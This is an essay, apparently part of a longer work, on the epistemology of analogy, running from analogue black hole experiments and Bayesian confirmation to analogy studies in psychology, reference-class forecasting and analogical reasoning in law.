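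Checking such a fact takes further inferences, which on Norton's theory rest on further facts. *The Material Theory of Induction* concedes that there is "something like a regress" here. Norton answers in *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference (Reply by the Author)* that scientists first assume some hypotheses without support, and that in a mature science the facts come to support one another. For example, astronomers who assume that the planets move in ellipses can infer from their observations that the sun attracts the planets by an inverse-square law, and those who assume the law can infer the ellipses. Each claim also has evidence of its own, so the reasoning is not simply circular. But people studying something new have few well-supported facts to draw on, so more of what they rely on is provisional.

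The diver's unfamiliar sea creature is a case of this kind. The idea that caffeine would keep it awake passes Bartha's test. For Norton, the inference is good only if some fact connects the creature with the animals we know, perhaps that its nerve cells have the receptors that caffeine blocks in humans. Nobody knows whether they do. So neither philosopher gives the diver a reason to be confident, and both would presumably welcome a search for the receptors. They disagree about whether the diver already has some support for the idea. Bartha thinks so, though only enough to justify looking, while on Norton's view the diver can't tell.

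Ignorance about a system does not always matter this much, because the fact someone needs may not depend on the details they lack. Galileo knew almost nothing about what the moon was made of. To infer that it had mountains, he mainly needed to know that sunlight travels in straight lines there, as it does on earth, and he had good reason to believe that. In the same book, according to lecture notes from Hobart and William Smith Colleges, he also suggested that the moon's large dark areas were seas. He was again comparing the moon with the earth, but this time he needed to know what the dark areas were made of. They are plains of volcanic rock, which can look as dark and smooth as water from a distance.

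## Whether tests on one system can support claims about another that cannot be tested

For three and a half centuries, no one could go to the moon to check Galileo's conclusions about it. When we can't test the target of an analogy directly, the analogy is of little use unless it makes its conclusion more probable. It is hard to explain with Bayes' theorem how it could, because an analogy usually consists of things the reasoner already knew.

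### Old evidence

Take the archaeologist with the marked Andean pots. Let H be the hypothesis that the ancient potters used the marks to tell their pots apart. The archaeologist already knows what the marks look like and how potters in Peru use similar ones today. Call all of this background knowledge K. The archaeologist's probability for H is then P(H | K), which already takes these facts into account. Setting the same facts out as an argument from analogy, and calling them evidence E, adds nothing to K:

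P(H | E and K) = P(H | K)

This is a version of the problem of old evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that many analogies concern hypotheses so new that nobody has given them a probability for the analogy to raise.

One might reply that noticing the likeness ought to count for something, since the archaeologist had never compared the two facts. Perhaps we need an extra rule that raises the probability of a hypothesis whenever a good analogy supports it. Van Fraassen's well-known objection is that people who follow any rule that raises probabilities without new evidence will accept bets that are certain to lose them money.

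Here is a simple version. Suppose the rule will move the archaeologist from 20 percent to 30 percent tomorrow, and a bookmaker knows this. A ticket pays $100 if H is true. Today the archaeologist thinks $20 is a fair price and sells the bookmaker a ticket. Tomorrow $30 will seem fair, and the archaeologist will buy the ticket back. That is a loss of $10 whether or not H is true, and the archaeologist could have seen it coming. (Ordinary learning is safe from this trick, because nobody knows in advance which way new evidence will point.)

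The philosopher Wesley Salmon gave analogy a role that avoids the problem. He thought it was one of the best ways to show that a hypothesis deserves a serious starting probability, which Bayes' theorem does not supply. The starting probability can matter a great deal. Suppose a test result is 20 times as probable if a hypothesis is true as if it is false. The result will raise a hypothesis that starts at 5 percent to 51 percent, but will raise one that starts at one in a million to only about one in 50,000. On this view, the mice's curved tails were a reason to start Schaumann's guess about meperidine closer to 5 percent than to one in a million. The bookmaker can't exploit this because there was no earlier probability to bet on, which also means that Salmon's suggestion works only for new hypotheses.

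Archaeologists often want to reconsider an old hypothesis using old data. Some Bayesians allow this by letting people revise their starting probabilities after further thought, without giving a rule for doing so. Without a rule, the bookmaker cannot foresee the change and so cannot set up the bets. This approach is probably close to what sensible people do, but it cannot settle a disagreement in which one archaeologist says that an analogy has raised the probability of H from 20 to 60 percent and another says it should have stayed at 20.

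Another solution is to gather new evidence. If researchers cannot test the target, they can experiment on something that stands in for it. Philosophers call this an analogue experiment. Its result is new, so the problem of old evidence does not arise, but the researchers need a reason to think that the stand-in behaves like the target.

Ordinary experiments need such a reason too. To find out how well the iron in the Earth's core conducts heat, geophysicists recreated the core's pressure and temperature by squeezing small samples of iron between diamonds and heating them with a laser. Evans and Thébault call an experiment internally valid if it justifies beliefs about the thing in the laboratory, and externally valid if it also justifies beliefs about things outside. External validity is fairly easy to argue for when both things are iron, but much harder when one is a cloud of cold atoms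 and the other is a black hole.

### Black holes and dumb holes

A black hole's horizon is the boundary from inside which nothing can escape, including light. In 1974 the physicist Stephen Hawking calculated that black holes should nevertheless give off radiation. In a common but rough picture, pairs of particles constantly appear in empty space and vanish again. When a pair appears at the horizon, one particle can fall in while the other gets away. From a distance, the escaping particles look like the glow of a warm body. In units that set the speed of light and Boltzmann's constant to 1, its temperature is

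T = ħκ / 2π

Here ħ is the reduced Planck constant and κ is the surface gravity, a measure of the black hole's pull at the horizon. Large black holes have a weaker surface gravity than small ones, so they are colder. A black hole with the mass of the sun would be about 60 billionths of a degree above absolute zero, while the microwave radiation that fills the universe is at 2.7 degrees. Physics World's *Thermal spectrum of analogue black hole puts Hawking radiation in a new light* explains that every known black hole absorbs enough of this radiation to mask whatever it emits.

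Hawking's calculation also has a weak point, called the trans-Planckian problem. Light climbing away from a horizon is stretched to longer wavelengths, and the stretching grows exponentially the closer to the horizon the light starts. Tracing the radiation back to its origin therefore leads to wavelengths below the Planck length of about 10⁻³⁵ meters. Hawking treated matter with quantum theory but space and time as smooth, and physicists expect that treatment to fail at such distances.

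In 1981 the physicist William Unruh found something similar in fluids. Water speeds up as it nears the drain of a bath. If it somehow flowed faster than sound travels through water, no sound from beyond that point could get back out. Unruh called such a system a dumb hole, in the sense of mute. Sound in the right kind of flow obeys an equation of the same form as the one for light around a black hole, so Hawking's calculation can be repeated for sound. The rate at which the flow speed v changes with distance r takes the place of surface gravity:

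T = (ħ / 2π) × dv/dr, at the place where v equals the speed of sound

Unruh's calculation has the same weak point as Hawking's. If the sound is traced back in time, its wavelengths become shorter than the gaps between molecules, and water can't be treated as a continuous fluid at that scale. But physicists know what a fluid is like at that scale, so they can find out whether the radiation survives when they take this into account. In 1995 Unruh computed the flow with short wavelengths behaving differently, and the radiation still appeared.

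Experimenters have since tried to produce it. In 2011 Silke Weinfurtner and colleagues sent long waves up a water channel against a current fast enough to block them, and found the conversion into shorter waves the theory predicts. They had to trigger the effect by making waves, whereas a black hole's radiation would arise spontaneously. Jeff Steinhauer, at the Technion in Israel, used a Bose–Einstein condensate, a gas so cold that its atoms behave as a single quantum object, and made part of it flow faster than sound. In 2016 he reported spontaneous radiation. According to *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments* (Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich, 2019), he measured the entanglement between ripples on the two sides of the horizon and did not detect the radiation directly. Nobody could measure this entanglement at a real black hole, since that would require looking inside. In 2019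 his group reported that the radiation had the temperature the theory predicts.

Not everyone accepts these results. Physics World notes that some claimed observations of Hawking radiation in analogue systems turned out to be wrong and others remain in dispute. *A Brief Review of Quantum Tunneling* (2025) mentions another effect that could have influenced what experimenters saw. Even if Steinhauer did observe Hawking radiation in his analogue system, it is not obvious that he learned anything about black holes.

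### The case for confirmation

Dardashti, Thébault and Winsberg (2014), in *Confirmation via Analogue Simulation*, argued that he could have. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Within certain limits, the theory of fluids describes the laboratory system well enough.
2. Within certain limits, Hawking's theory describes black holes well enough.
3. The equations of the two theories have the same form.
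4. We can't observe whether black holes radiate, but we can observe whether the laboratory system does.
5. It does, so black holes do too.

They agree that matching equations are not enough, as Achinstein's swans and line segments also show. They add a claim of universality, meaning that systems made of very different stuff behave alike because the details of the stuff don't matter. Near certain phase transitions, for example, fluids and magnets follow the same laws. For Hawking radiation, the details that might matter are those at very short wavelengths. Unruh and Ralf Schützhold calculated in 2005 that, under some assumptions, these details hardly affect the radiation, either in fluids or around black holes. Seeing the effect in several different media would further support the claim of universality.

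Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues (2019), in *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments*, turned the argument into a Bayesian model with four statements:

- X: physics at very short wavelengths makes no significant difference to the radiation.
- M: Hawking's theory describes black holes adequately.
- A: the fluid theory describes the laboratory system adequately.
- E: the experiment shows the radiation.

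X makes both M and A more probable, and A makes E more probable. Seeing E therefore raises the probability of A, which raises that of X, which raises that of M. If X is neither certain nor impossible, P(M | E) is provably greater than P(M). Without X, nothing connects M to A, so P(M | E) equals P(M) however well the equations match.

An example with numbers like theirs shows how the support builds up. Let X start at 50 percent. Let M have a probability of 90 percent if X is true and 10 percent if it is false, so that M also starts at 50 percent. Suppose each successful experiment in a new medium is 1.9 times as probable if X is true as if it is false. The first success raises M to 62 percent, the second to 73, the third to 80 and the fourth to 84. Further successes can never raise it past 90, because even someone certain of X would give Hawking's theory a probability of only 90 percent. Dardashti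 and colleagues conclude that even a huge variety of these experiments would not settle the matter.

They also prove, more oddly, that an experiment supports the claim about black holes more when the physics of the medium is less well understood. This makes some sense, because people learn little from a result they expected. It seems to follow that experimenters should choose poorly understood media, but Nappo and Cangiotti reject this advice because experimenters need to understand a medium well to recognize Hawking radiation in it at all. The proof assumes that other things are equal, and in practice they won't be, because a surprising signal from a poorly understood liquid might well be something other than Hawking radiation.

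### Does it assume what is in doubt?

Crowther and colleagues think that the second step makes the whole argument beg the question. Hawking's theory entails that black holes radiate, so anyone who assumes that it describes black holes has already assumed the conclusion. The theory also combines quantum theory with curved space and time in a way that physicists have barely tested, and Hawking radiation would be one of the few direct tests of it. In their view, the experiments can show that anything the theory describes will radiate, but not that it describes black holes.

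They see a weaker form of the same assumption in the Bayesian model, where someone has to draw the line connecting X to M. They compare this with a dispute about consciousness. A functionalist, who thinks anything organized in the right way is conscious, gives that thesis a probability of 75 percent, while a dualist gives it 1 percent. Both then observe thousands of conscious humans. If they reason as in the model, both should become more confident that some other suitably organized system is conscious, such as the population of China as a whole. The dualist will reasonably object that looking at humans doesn't address the question. In the same way, laboratory work would make us ever more certain about black holes "without ever looking at a black hole".

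The charge of begging the question seems right about the five steps but too strong for the Bayesian model. One can suppose that black holes *may* be like the laboratory systems without supposing that they radiate, and Crowther and colleagues admit that some increase in probability then follows. But their example shows that the size of the increase depends on a link that the experiments do not test.

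Nappo and Cangiotti (2022) reply in *What is so special about analogue simulations?* that these experiments are ordinary arguments from analogy and meet Hesse's three conditions. First, the likeness is material in her sense, because people compared black holes with waterfalls long before they compared the equations. Second, the connection between a horizon and radiation in the fluid might well hold for black holes too, since both calculations give sensible answers while relying on equations beyond their proper range. Third, nobody knows of a critical difference. Unruh has written that something could make gravity behave differently but that "it is hard to imagine what that something could be".

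They respond to the charge of begging the question by saying that Galileo did the same. He had to assume that light travels in straight lines on the moon, which nobody had confirmed, yet the shadows he saw surely gave some support to his claim that the moon has mountains. In a revised version of the paper, *What's so special about black hole simulations?*, Nappo and Cangiotti (2025) add that astronomers routinely predict the properties of distant stars from those of nearer ones, though they can't visit either. They conclude that the experiments give Hawking's prediction limited but real support.

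This position is sensible, but the comparison with Galileo makes the black hole experiments look stronger than they are. Galileo had seen dark patches move across the moon as shadows do, so he had evidence from the moon itself. Nobody has seen anything come out of a black hole that Hawking's theory is needed to explain. Nappo and Cangiotti acknowledge this difference and say that the inference from dumb holes is closer to one from mice to people. Unruh's remark is also not very reassuring, because nineteenth-century physicists found it hard to imagine how light could be a wave without a medium, and it turned out not to need one.

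Physicists disagree about how much they have learned from analogue experiments. Balbinot and Fabbri (2025), in *Some considerations on BEC analogue black holes*, write that these experiments have verified Hawking's prediction, "although in an indirect way". Steinhauer found that the spectrum of his sound radiation was featureless, and told a reporter that this suggests Hawking radiation carries no information about what fell into the black hole, which would bear on a deep puzzle in physics. According to Nautilus' *Philosophers Debate New Sonic Black Hole Discovery*, most researchers on quantum gravity disagree. They have good reason to, because whether information escapes may depend on fine details of space and time that a fluid does not share. Even Winsberg, who defends the experiments, told Quanta Magazine that space-time might depart from smoothness in ways nobody has thought of.

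A 2026 experiment with pulses of light raises a similar difficulty. If a black hole radiates, it must lose energy, so it should slowly shrink. Live Science's *Smaller than the tiniest scale in nature* reports that physicists saw this kind of recoil for the first time in the experiment, where producing the radiation shifted a little of the pulse's own light to a different color. But the equations for black holes and their analogues match only when the recoil is small enough to ignore. How a black hole responds to losing energy depends on the laws of gravity, which a pulse of light doesn't reproduce.

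### A toy model

A much simpler model than the one with four statements shows what the two sides disagree about. Its numbers are all invented for illustration. Let x be the probability that one mechanism governs both the source and the target, so that either both show the effect or neither does. If there is no shared mechanism, the two are independent, and each has a 50 percent chance of showing the effect. The model assumes that a shared mechanism would also have a 50 percent chance of producing it. The target therefore has a 50 percent chance of showing the effect before any experiment.

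Now the source shows the effect. If the mechanism is shared, the target must show it too. If not, the target's chance is still 0.5. So the new probability is

x + 0.5(1 − x)

If x is 0.5, the target's probability rises from 50 to 75 percent. If x is 0.1, it rises to only 55 percent. The experiment helps only as far as the link is already credible, so someone like Unruh and someone like Crowther can draw very different conclusions about black holes from the same successful experiment.

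The experiment also does not change x. The source had a 0.5 chance of showing the effect whether or not it shared a mechanism with the target, so observing the effect in the source is not evidence for or against the link. Even if Steinhauer confirmed his result by repeating the experiment a thousand times, the link would be no more credible.

A second laboratory system of a different kind can provide stronger evidence about the target. Suppose x is now the probability that one mechanism governs all three systems, and that otherwise all three are independent. Two successes are more likely if there is a common mechanism, so seeing both raises x. If x starts at 0.1, the probability that the target shows the effect rises from 55 percent after the first success to 59 percent after the second. This is why Dardashti and colleagues want experiments in many media.

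But the two laboratory systems might share a mechanism that the target lacks. If all of the remaining 90 percent goes to this possibility, the second success adds nothing, and the target stays at 55 percent. Water and cold gases are both made of atoms in ordinary space, and nobody knows what space itself is made of, if anything. This possibility therefore deserves considerable weight, which weakens the argument from variety.

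### Testing drugs on animals

Researchers who test drugs on animals also use a stand-in, and they have better reason to trust it. Mice and people share much of their biology because they have a common ancestor. More importantly, people eventually take the drugs that do well in animals, so researchers can see whether the animal results were a good guide. After enough drugs, they can measure how well animal results predict human ones, whereas researchers using the toy model have to guess how well its results apply to the target.

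In the best-known measurement, from 2000, Harry Olson and colleagues collected data from 12 drug companies on 150 compounds that had caused 221 separate harms in people. Animal tests had shown a corresponding harm in 71 percent of cases. Rodents alone had shown it in 43 percent, and other animals, mainly dogs and monkeys, in 63 percent. Animal results matched human ones most often for harm to the blood, the gut and the heart, and least often for harm to the skin.

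The 71 percent is the chance that animals reacted badly to a drug given that people did. A drug company wants to know the reverse, the chance that people will react badly given that animals did. To work that out, the company would also need to know how often drugs that are safe for people harm animals. If that were 71 percent too, the animal tests would be worthless, by the same reasoning as with the rotating planets. The survey could not provide this figure because it covered only drugs that had harmed people. The figure would be hard for anyone to get, since companies usually abandon a drug that badly injures animals and never find out what it would have done to patients.

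Benjamin Ineichen and colleagues studied benefits in 2024 by combining 122 reviews that covered 367 treatments. Positive results in animals agreed with the results in people 86 percent of the time, but only 5 percent of the treatments received regulatory approval. These figures are compatible because only about half the treatments ever reached a study in people, and regulators require much more than one encouraging trial.

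Tests that are reliable on average can still fail in a particular case. In London in 2006, six volunteers took an antibody called TGN1412, at a dose 500 times smaller than one that monkeys had tolerated. All six became critically ill within hours, but survived. Researchers later found that certain human immune cells carry the molecule the drug acts on, while the same cells in those monkeys do not. This was a critical difference in Bartha's sense, and nobody knew to look for it before the trial.

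Physicists have no record of this kind for black holes, because they have never been able to compare a prediction from a dumb hole with a real black hole. But a black hole much smaller than any that astronomers know of would be hot, and would get hotter as it shrank, until it ended in a burst of gamma rays. The Fermi space telescope has been looking for such bursts from black holes left over from the early universe. If it found one, physicists could check Hawking's theory directly. Crowther and colleagues accept that experiments on dumb holes could then confirm claims about black holes, just as ordinary experiments do. Some other targets are also out of reach only for now, such as the future AI models that researchers hope to learn about by experimenting on present ones.

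## How well people predict by analogy

Psychologists and forecasting researchers have tested how well people use analogies by giving them problems and predictions with known answers, much as drug researchers can compare animal results with what later happened to patients. Most people can use an analogy that someone points out, but they are much worse at noticing a useful one themselves.

### The general and the tumor

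Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, gave students a puzzle devised by the psychologist Karl Duncker. A patient has an inoperable stomach tumor. Rays strong enough to destroy it would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, and weaker rays would harm neither. One good answer, which few people think of unaided, is to aim many weak rays at the tumor from different directions at once, so that they add up only where they meet.

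In one experiment, 143 students tried to work out how a doctor could destroy a tumor with rays without harming the healthy tissue around it. The answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumor from different directions. Some students first read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. The roads to it are mined so that small groups can pass safely but a whole army can't, so he sends a small group down each road and they meet at the fortress. Another group read about a general who sends soldiers down the same roads to put on a parade. The researchers told everyone who read a story that it might give them a hint. Of the students who read about the attack, 76 percent found the answer, compared with 49 percent of those who read about the parade and 8 percent of those who read no story. The soldiers move in the same way in both stories, but in the parade story the general doesn't split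 up the army to overcome a target.

A later experiment tested whether students would use the story without a hint. Twenty-seven students memorized three stories, including the one about the attack, for what they thought was a memory test, and then tried to solve the tumor problem. The researchers told 12 of them that one of the stories might help, and 11 of these found the answer. Only 3 of the other 15 did, and Gick and Holyoak thought that probably just one of the three had noticed the connection. Both groups remembered the story about equally well, so forgetting doesn't explain why the students without a hint did worse.

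Pedone et al. (2001) summarize these experiments and some that followed in 1983. About 10 percent of people solve the problem with no story, about 30 percent solve it after reading a story, and roughly another 50 percent solve it after a hint. Bauernschmidt, in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, repeated the 1980 experiment and also found that the hint helped. In a more encouraging experiment by Christensen and Schunn (2005), people who were stuck on a puzzle sometimes used a parallel they came across later, without prompting. Gick and Holyoak had also tried giving the problem before the story, but it made no difference to how many students noticed the connection.

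The stories could also mislead. Eight of the ten students who read a version in which the general digs a tunnel under the mines suggested cutting or tunneling through to the tumor, although the problem rules out an operation. Five of the ten students who read no story suggested this too, so the effect may be small. Even a helpful story narrowed people's thinking. In the experiment with 143 students, 28 percent of those without a story suggested protecting the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive to the rays, compared with 2 percent of those who read about the attack.

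### Munich, Vietnam and Addison

Someone who has thought of converging rays can fairly easily see that they would work. A forecaster usually can't check a prediction so quickly, so a misleading comparison can do more damage.

In *Seeing the past in the present*, Gilovich (1981) asked 42 political science students how the United States should respond to an invented crisis in which an aggressive country threatened a small neighbor. Some read a version with details that recalled the Munich agreement of 1938, when Britain and France let Hitler annex part of Czechoslovakia. Refugees fled in boxcars, for instance, and officials held a briefing in Winston Churchill Hall. In another version, the refugees fled in small boats and the briefing was in Dean Rusk Hall, named after the secretary of state during much of the Vietnam War. These details were irrelevant to the decision, but students who read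 the Munich version recommended stronger intervention.

Gilovich found something similar among 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches, who judge talent for a living. They rated invented players more highly when the descriptions included irrelevant comparisons with current professional players. All three samples were small.

*When History Seems to Repeat Itself* (Ghilani, Luminet and Klein, 2022) tested whether historical lessons change what people predict about real events. Some participants read that the harsh Versailles treaty of 1919 had helped cause the Second World War, and others read that leniency at Munich had. They then read an invented article that described American policy toward Iran's nuclear program as either tough or conciliatory, and estimated how Iran would behave. Participants who applied the lesson should have expected Iran to behave worse when the United States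 seemed to be repeating the mistake they had read about.

Among 132 mostly Belgian students, forecasts were about 12 points more pessimistic in this situation, on a scale from −100 to 100. Among 392 British participants, the averages hardly differed. Across the team's four experiments, the effect was only 0.08 standard deviations, although it was about 0.24 for people who knew less than most about the current situation. So a historical lesson probably influences predictions a little, mainly when people know little about the current situation.

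Psychologists have also argued about whether a single metaphor can change people's views on policy. In 2011 Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky gave 485 students a paragraph about rising crime in an invented city called Addison. Some read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city and others that it was a virus infecting it, with the same statistics in both versions. About three-quarters of the first group proposed stronger law enforcement, compared with a little over half of the second, who were more likely to suggest dealing with the causes of crime. Very few students said that the metaphor had influenced them. LawAI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* points out that stronger law enforcement was the more popular answer in both groups, so the metaphor changed only the size of the majority.

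Gerard Steen, Gudrun Reijnierse and Christian Burgers reported four follow-up experiments in 2014. They added a version of the paragraph with no metaphor, which the original study had lacked, and removed other wording that might have reinforced the beast or virus metaphor. In two of the experiments, they asked for people's preferences both before and after they read the paragraph. They found no effect of the metaphor. Reading about crime made people more favorable to law enforcement, whichever version they read.

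Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 that opinions about crime had changed since their first study, so the original list of answers no longer measured the same thing. When they took this into account, they found an effect again. They may be right, but an effect that appears with some lists of answers and not others is probably not large.

Analogies do seem to help people persuade others. In three experiments, Blair, Lendway and Schwartz (*Learning From Yesterday, Today*, 2024) described foreign policy crises to 4,444 Americans. When the president in the story justified a policy with a historical analogy, the share of people who thought the policy was the best strategy rose by 7.4 percentage points. Other reasoned justifications, such as expert advice, worked about as well. The experiments didn't measure whether the analogies led to good policies, and the historian Ernest May concluded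 in 1973 that American officials tended to seize on the first comparison that came to mind without testing it.

### Structured analogies

Even a sensible comparison helps little if nobody knows how the earlier case turned out. When the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, officials relied on a comparison with Milford Haven, a port in Wales. Critics pointed out in 1986 that Milford Haven had not been operating long enough to show that it was safe. Ten years later the tanker *Sea Empress* ran aground nearby and spilled about 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

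Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, which they published in a journal in 2007, use this example. They suspect that forecasters often look for one analogy that supports what they already expect and then stop. Their alternative has five steps:

1. An administrator writes a short, accurate description of the situation, with a list of possible outcomes where feasible.
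2. The administrator recruits experts who are likely to know of similar situations, preferably at least five.
3. Each expert describes as many similar past cases as possible.
4. The expert lists the similarities and differences, rates each case's similarity to the new situation from 0 to 10, and records which of the possible outcomes best matches what happened in that case.
5. The administrator derives a forecast from these answers by a rule chosen in advance.

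Green and Armstrong's rule was to predict the same outcome as in the case that the expert had rated most similar. For example, one expert compared a telephone company's hostile bid for another with a bank takeover (rated 8 for similarity), a merger of government agencies (4) and a merger of two facilities (3). The bank takeover had succeeded at about the price first offered, so the prediction was that the telephone company's bid would too.

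The researchers tested the procedure on eight real conflicts, most of them disguised so that experts would not recognize them. In one, nurses threatened to strike for more pay, and in another, two countries moved troops to their border in a quarrel over a dam. Each conflict had between three and six possible outcomes. The percentages below are averages that give each conflict equal weight:

| Source of the forecasts | Correct |
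|---|---|
| Chance | 28% |
| Experts using unaided judgment | 32% |
| Experts' own forecasts after listing analogies | 42% |
| The rule, applied to the experts' analogies | 46% |
| The rule, where the expert gave one analogy | 38% |
| The rule, where the expert gave two or more | 56% |
| The rule, where the expert gave two or more and had direct experience of the closest | 60% |

If the procedure made no difference, an advantage as large as 46 percent over 32 percent would occur about 4 percent of the time. But the results varied widely between conflicts. In the dam dispute, the rule was right in 11 of 12 forecasts, while unaided experts were right half the time. In the telephone takeover, the rule was right in only 1 of 12, which is worse than guessing. Unaided experts also did better than the rule on the nurses' dispute.

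The rule also did better than the experts who supplied the analogies. In 22 cases, an expert's forecast contradicted the outcomes of his or her analogies. The experts were right in 25 percent of these cases, and the rule would have been right in 45 percent. Experience as a conflict specialist didn't help, and neither did discussing the problem with colleagues. Direct experience of the case used as an analogy seems to have helped.

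Forecasters should probably collect several analogies, but the figures in the table are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because the researchers did not tell some experts to find one analogy and others to find three. Experts who thought of several may simply have known more or tried harder. The extra analogies also did not help by averaging out errors, since accuracy fell to about 40 percent when Green and Armstrong tried four ways of pooling all 210 analogies. A longer list may still help because it gives the expert a better chance of finding a close match.

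The comparison with unaided judgment has a similar weakness, because Green and Armstrong did not assign experts to the two methods at random. Relatively few completed the longer task, so those who did may have been unusually conscientious. The study covered only eight conflicts, and the 60 percent in the last row comes from 23 forecasts, so that figure could easily be too high. In an earlier test in 1993, Shelby McIntyre and colleagues used a related method to predict sales during store promotions, and it was no more accurate than an expert buyer.

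### Reference classes

A forecaster can ask how often something happened in a whole set of past cases instead of looking for the closest one. That set is the reference class, and the frequency is the base rate. Green and Armstrong repeat a story told by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who was working with a small team on a new school curriculum in Israel and asked the members how long they would need. Their answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked one of them, who knew a lot about such projects, to think of similar teams. The man said that about 40 percent had given up and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years. He also said that the present team was probably below average, and the work ended up taking eight years.

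The man already knew this when he made his first estimate but had not thought to use it, much as Gick and Holyoak's students had not thought to use the story about the general. In a 1994 experiment, Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked 123 people to predict when they would finish a computer assignment. Those who first recalled similar tasks, particularly if they also described how those tasks related to this one, made less optimistic predictions. They were about twice as likely to finish by the time they had predicted.

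The planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg turned this idea into a procedure called reference-class forecasting. The forecaster chooses a class of finished projects, works out how far their costs exceeded the estimates, and adjusts the new estimate to match. In figures Flyvbjerg prepared for the British government in 2004, half of the 46 rail projects had gone over budget by at least 40 percent, and a fifth by more than 57 percent. A planner willing to accept an even chance of an overrun would therefore add 40 percent to the estimate for a new railway, and one willing to accept only a one-in-five chance would add 57 percent.

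In 2016 Jordy Batselier and Mario Vanhoucke compared reference-class forecasting with other standard methods on data from real projects and found that it predicted both cost and duration best. Some evidence also comes from politics. In a forecasting tournament funded by the US government, researchers randomly assigned some people to a short training course that included advice on finding comparison classes. Welton Chang and colleagues reported in 2016 that the trained forecasters' scores were 6 to 11 percent better over four years. The course also covered other techniques, so the advice on comparison classes can't be credited with the whole improvement.

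### Which class?

Every case belongs to many classes, and their base rates can differ. This is the reference-class problem. The nineteenth-century logician John Venn illustrated it with invented figures. Suppose that nine out of ten English people who go to live in Madeira are harmed by the climate, and that nine out of ten people with tuberculosis benefit from it. An English person with tuberculosis belongs to both classes, so the two base rates lead to opposite predictions about whether moving there would help.

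The two figures don't determine the chance that an English visitor with tuberculosis will benefit. Suppose they come from 1,000 English visitors and 1,000 visitors with tuberculosis, and that 50 people belong to both groups. The chance for those 50 could be anything from 0 to 100 percent, because all of them might have been among the 100 patients who did not benefit, or all might have been among the 100 English visitors who were not harmed.

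There may be only two people, or none, who also match the patient's age, occupation and medical history, which limits the obvious remedy of looking at the 50 people most like the patient. Narrowing the class makes its cases more like the new one, but the resulting figure is less reliable because it is based on fewer cases.

Real forecasters face the same choice. In 2004 the engineering firm Arup used Flyvbjerg's figures to review a plan for a tram line from the center of Edinburgh to the airport and beyond, with a basic cost of £255 million. Trams run on rails, so Arup used the rail projects and added 40 percent, which gave £357 million. But trams also run along city streets, and much of the work is digging up roads. Flyvbjerg also had data on 172 road projects, half of which had gone over budget by at least 15 percent. Using that class would have given £293 million. British tram systems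 would have been a closer match than either class, but Britain had built only a handful of modern ones.

Edinburgh later built most of this line, as far as the airport, under a scheme that also included a section north of the city center. The trams started running in 2014 without that section, after the work had cost £776 million against a budget of £545 million for the longer route. The overrun of at least 42 percent favors the rail figure, though this is only one case and Arup had reviewed a different budget. Arup's choice in 2004 rested on a judgment about what makes trams expensive, which it could not have settled by counting past projects. A promoter who wanted a low estimate could have argued for roads, just as an advocate can pick convenient similarities. Choosing the class before looking at its base rate makes this harder.

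### New technologies

The same precaution makes sense for analogies. Forecasters should list the cases and record how each turned out before they settle on an answer, and then follow a rule to reach one. Green and Armstrong's results support using these steps together, but they don't show how much each one contributes.

Predicting by analogy is harder for a technology without close precedents. Green and Armstrong accept that their procedure works only when experts can think of analogies, and forecasts from a single analogy were right only 38 percent of the time, not much better than unaided judgment. They could also list the possible outcomes of a strike or a takeover, but nobody can list everything that might happen with a technology that is new in important ways. And people remember technologies that changed the world much better than ones that came to nothing, so the examples that come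 to mind are a biased sample. Anyone who applies base rates from past technologies to AI has to deal with these difficulties as well as with choosing a reference class.

Some narrower questions have good reference classes. For example, many companies have built power stations, so forecasters can estimate how long it will take to supply a new data center with electricity. For broader questions, people who argue by analogy could at least write down which past case they rely on, what it leads them to expect, and by when. Others could then count how often such predictions came true, as pharmacologists have done for predictions from animal tests.

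## Why courts reason by analogy, and how they have applied it to AI

Courts have compared cases for centuries without counting how often their comparisons led to correct predictions. They can defend the practice without such a record because a judge who follows an earlier decision in a similar case is mostly choosing how to treat the people involved, rather than predicting something. There are good reasons to make that choice consistently.

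### The snail, the lift and the crane

In 1928 May Donoghue drank ginger beer in a Scottish café, from an opaque bottle that a friend had bought for her. She said that a decomposing snail came out of the bottle and that she fell ill. She had no contract with anyone, since she hadn't paid for the drink, so she sued the manufacturer for carelessness. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that manufacturers must take reasonable care if carelessness could foreseeably harm a consumer who has no chance to examine the product first. (The Lords ruled on the assumption that her story was true. The case then settled, so nobody ever proved that there was a snail.)

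The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two cases in which people tried to use this principle. In *Haseldine v Daw* (1941), an engineering firm had repaired a lift so badly that it collapsed. The court held the firm liable, even though the case involved a lift rather than a drink and the firm had repaired the lift rather than made it. In *Farr v Butters* (1932), a defective crane injured a workman who had been able to examine it and knew about the defects. The court refused to apply the principle.

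| | Ginger beer | Lift | Crane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless party | manufacturer | repair firm | manufacturer |
| Could the victim have checked for the defect? | no | no | yes, and he knew of it |
| Does the principle apply? | yes | yes | no |

These decisions fit Bartha's test well. The Lords had given their reasons, so later judges could see which features of the ginger beer case the duty depended on, much as a mathematician can consult a written proof. The chance to examine the crane was a critical difference, unlike the many differences between a lift and a bottle.

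Judges still have to decide how broadly to read a principle. The legal philosopher Grant Lamond, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, points out that a bottle of ginger beer is a beverage, an article for human use, and a thing that can injure people if its maker is careless. A principle about beverages would not cover lifts. The reasons in a judgment usually support one reading, but sometimes a later court has to settle the question.

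### How a judge distinguishes a case

Lawyers distinguish precedent from analogy. If a new case is the same as an earlier one in every respect that matters legally, the earlier decision is a precedent, and lower courts must follow it even if they think it was wrong. If the new case is only similar, the earlier decision is an analogy, which a judge may weigh against other reasons. Whether two things are similar depends on the legal question. In Lamond's example, knives are like guns if the question is about weapons, and like teaspoons if it is about cutlery.

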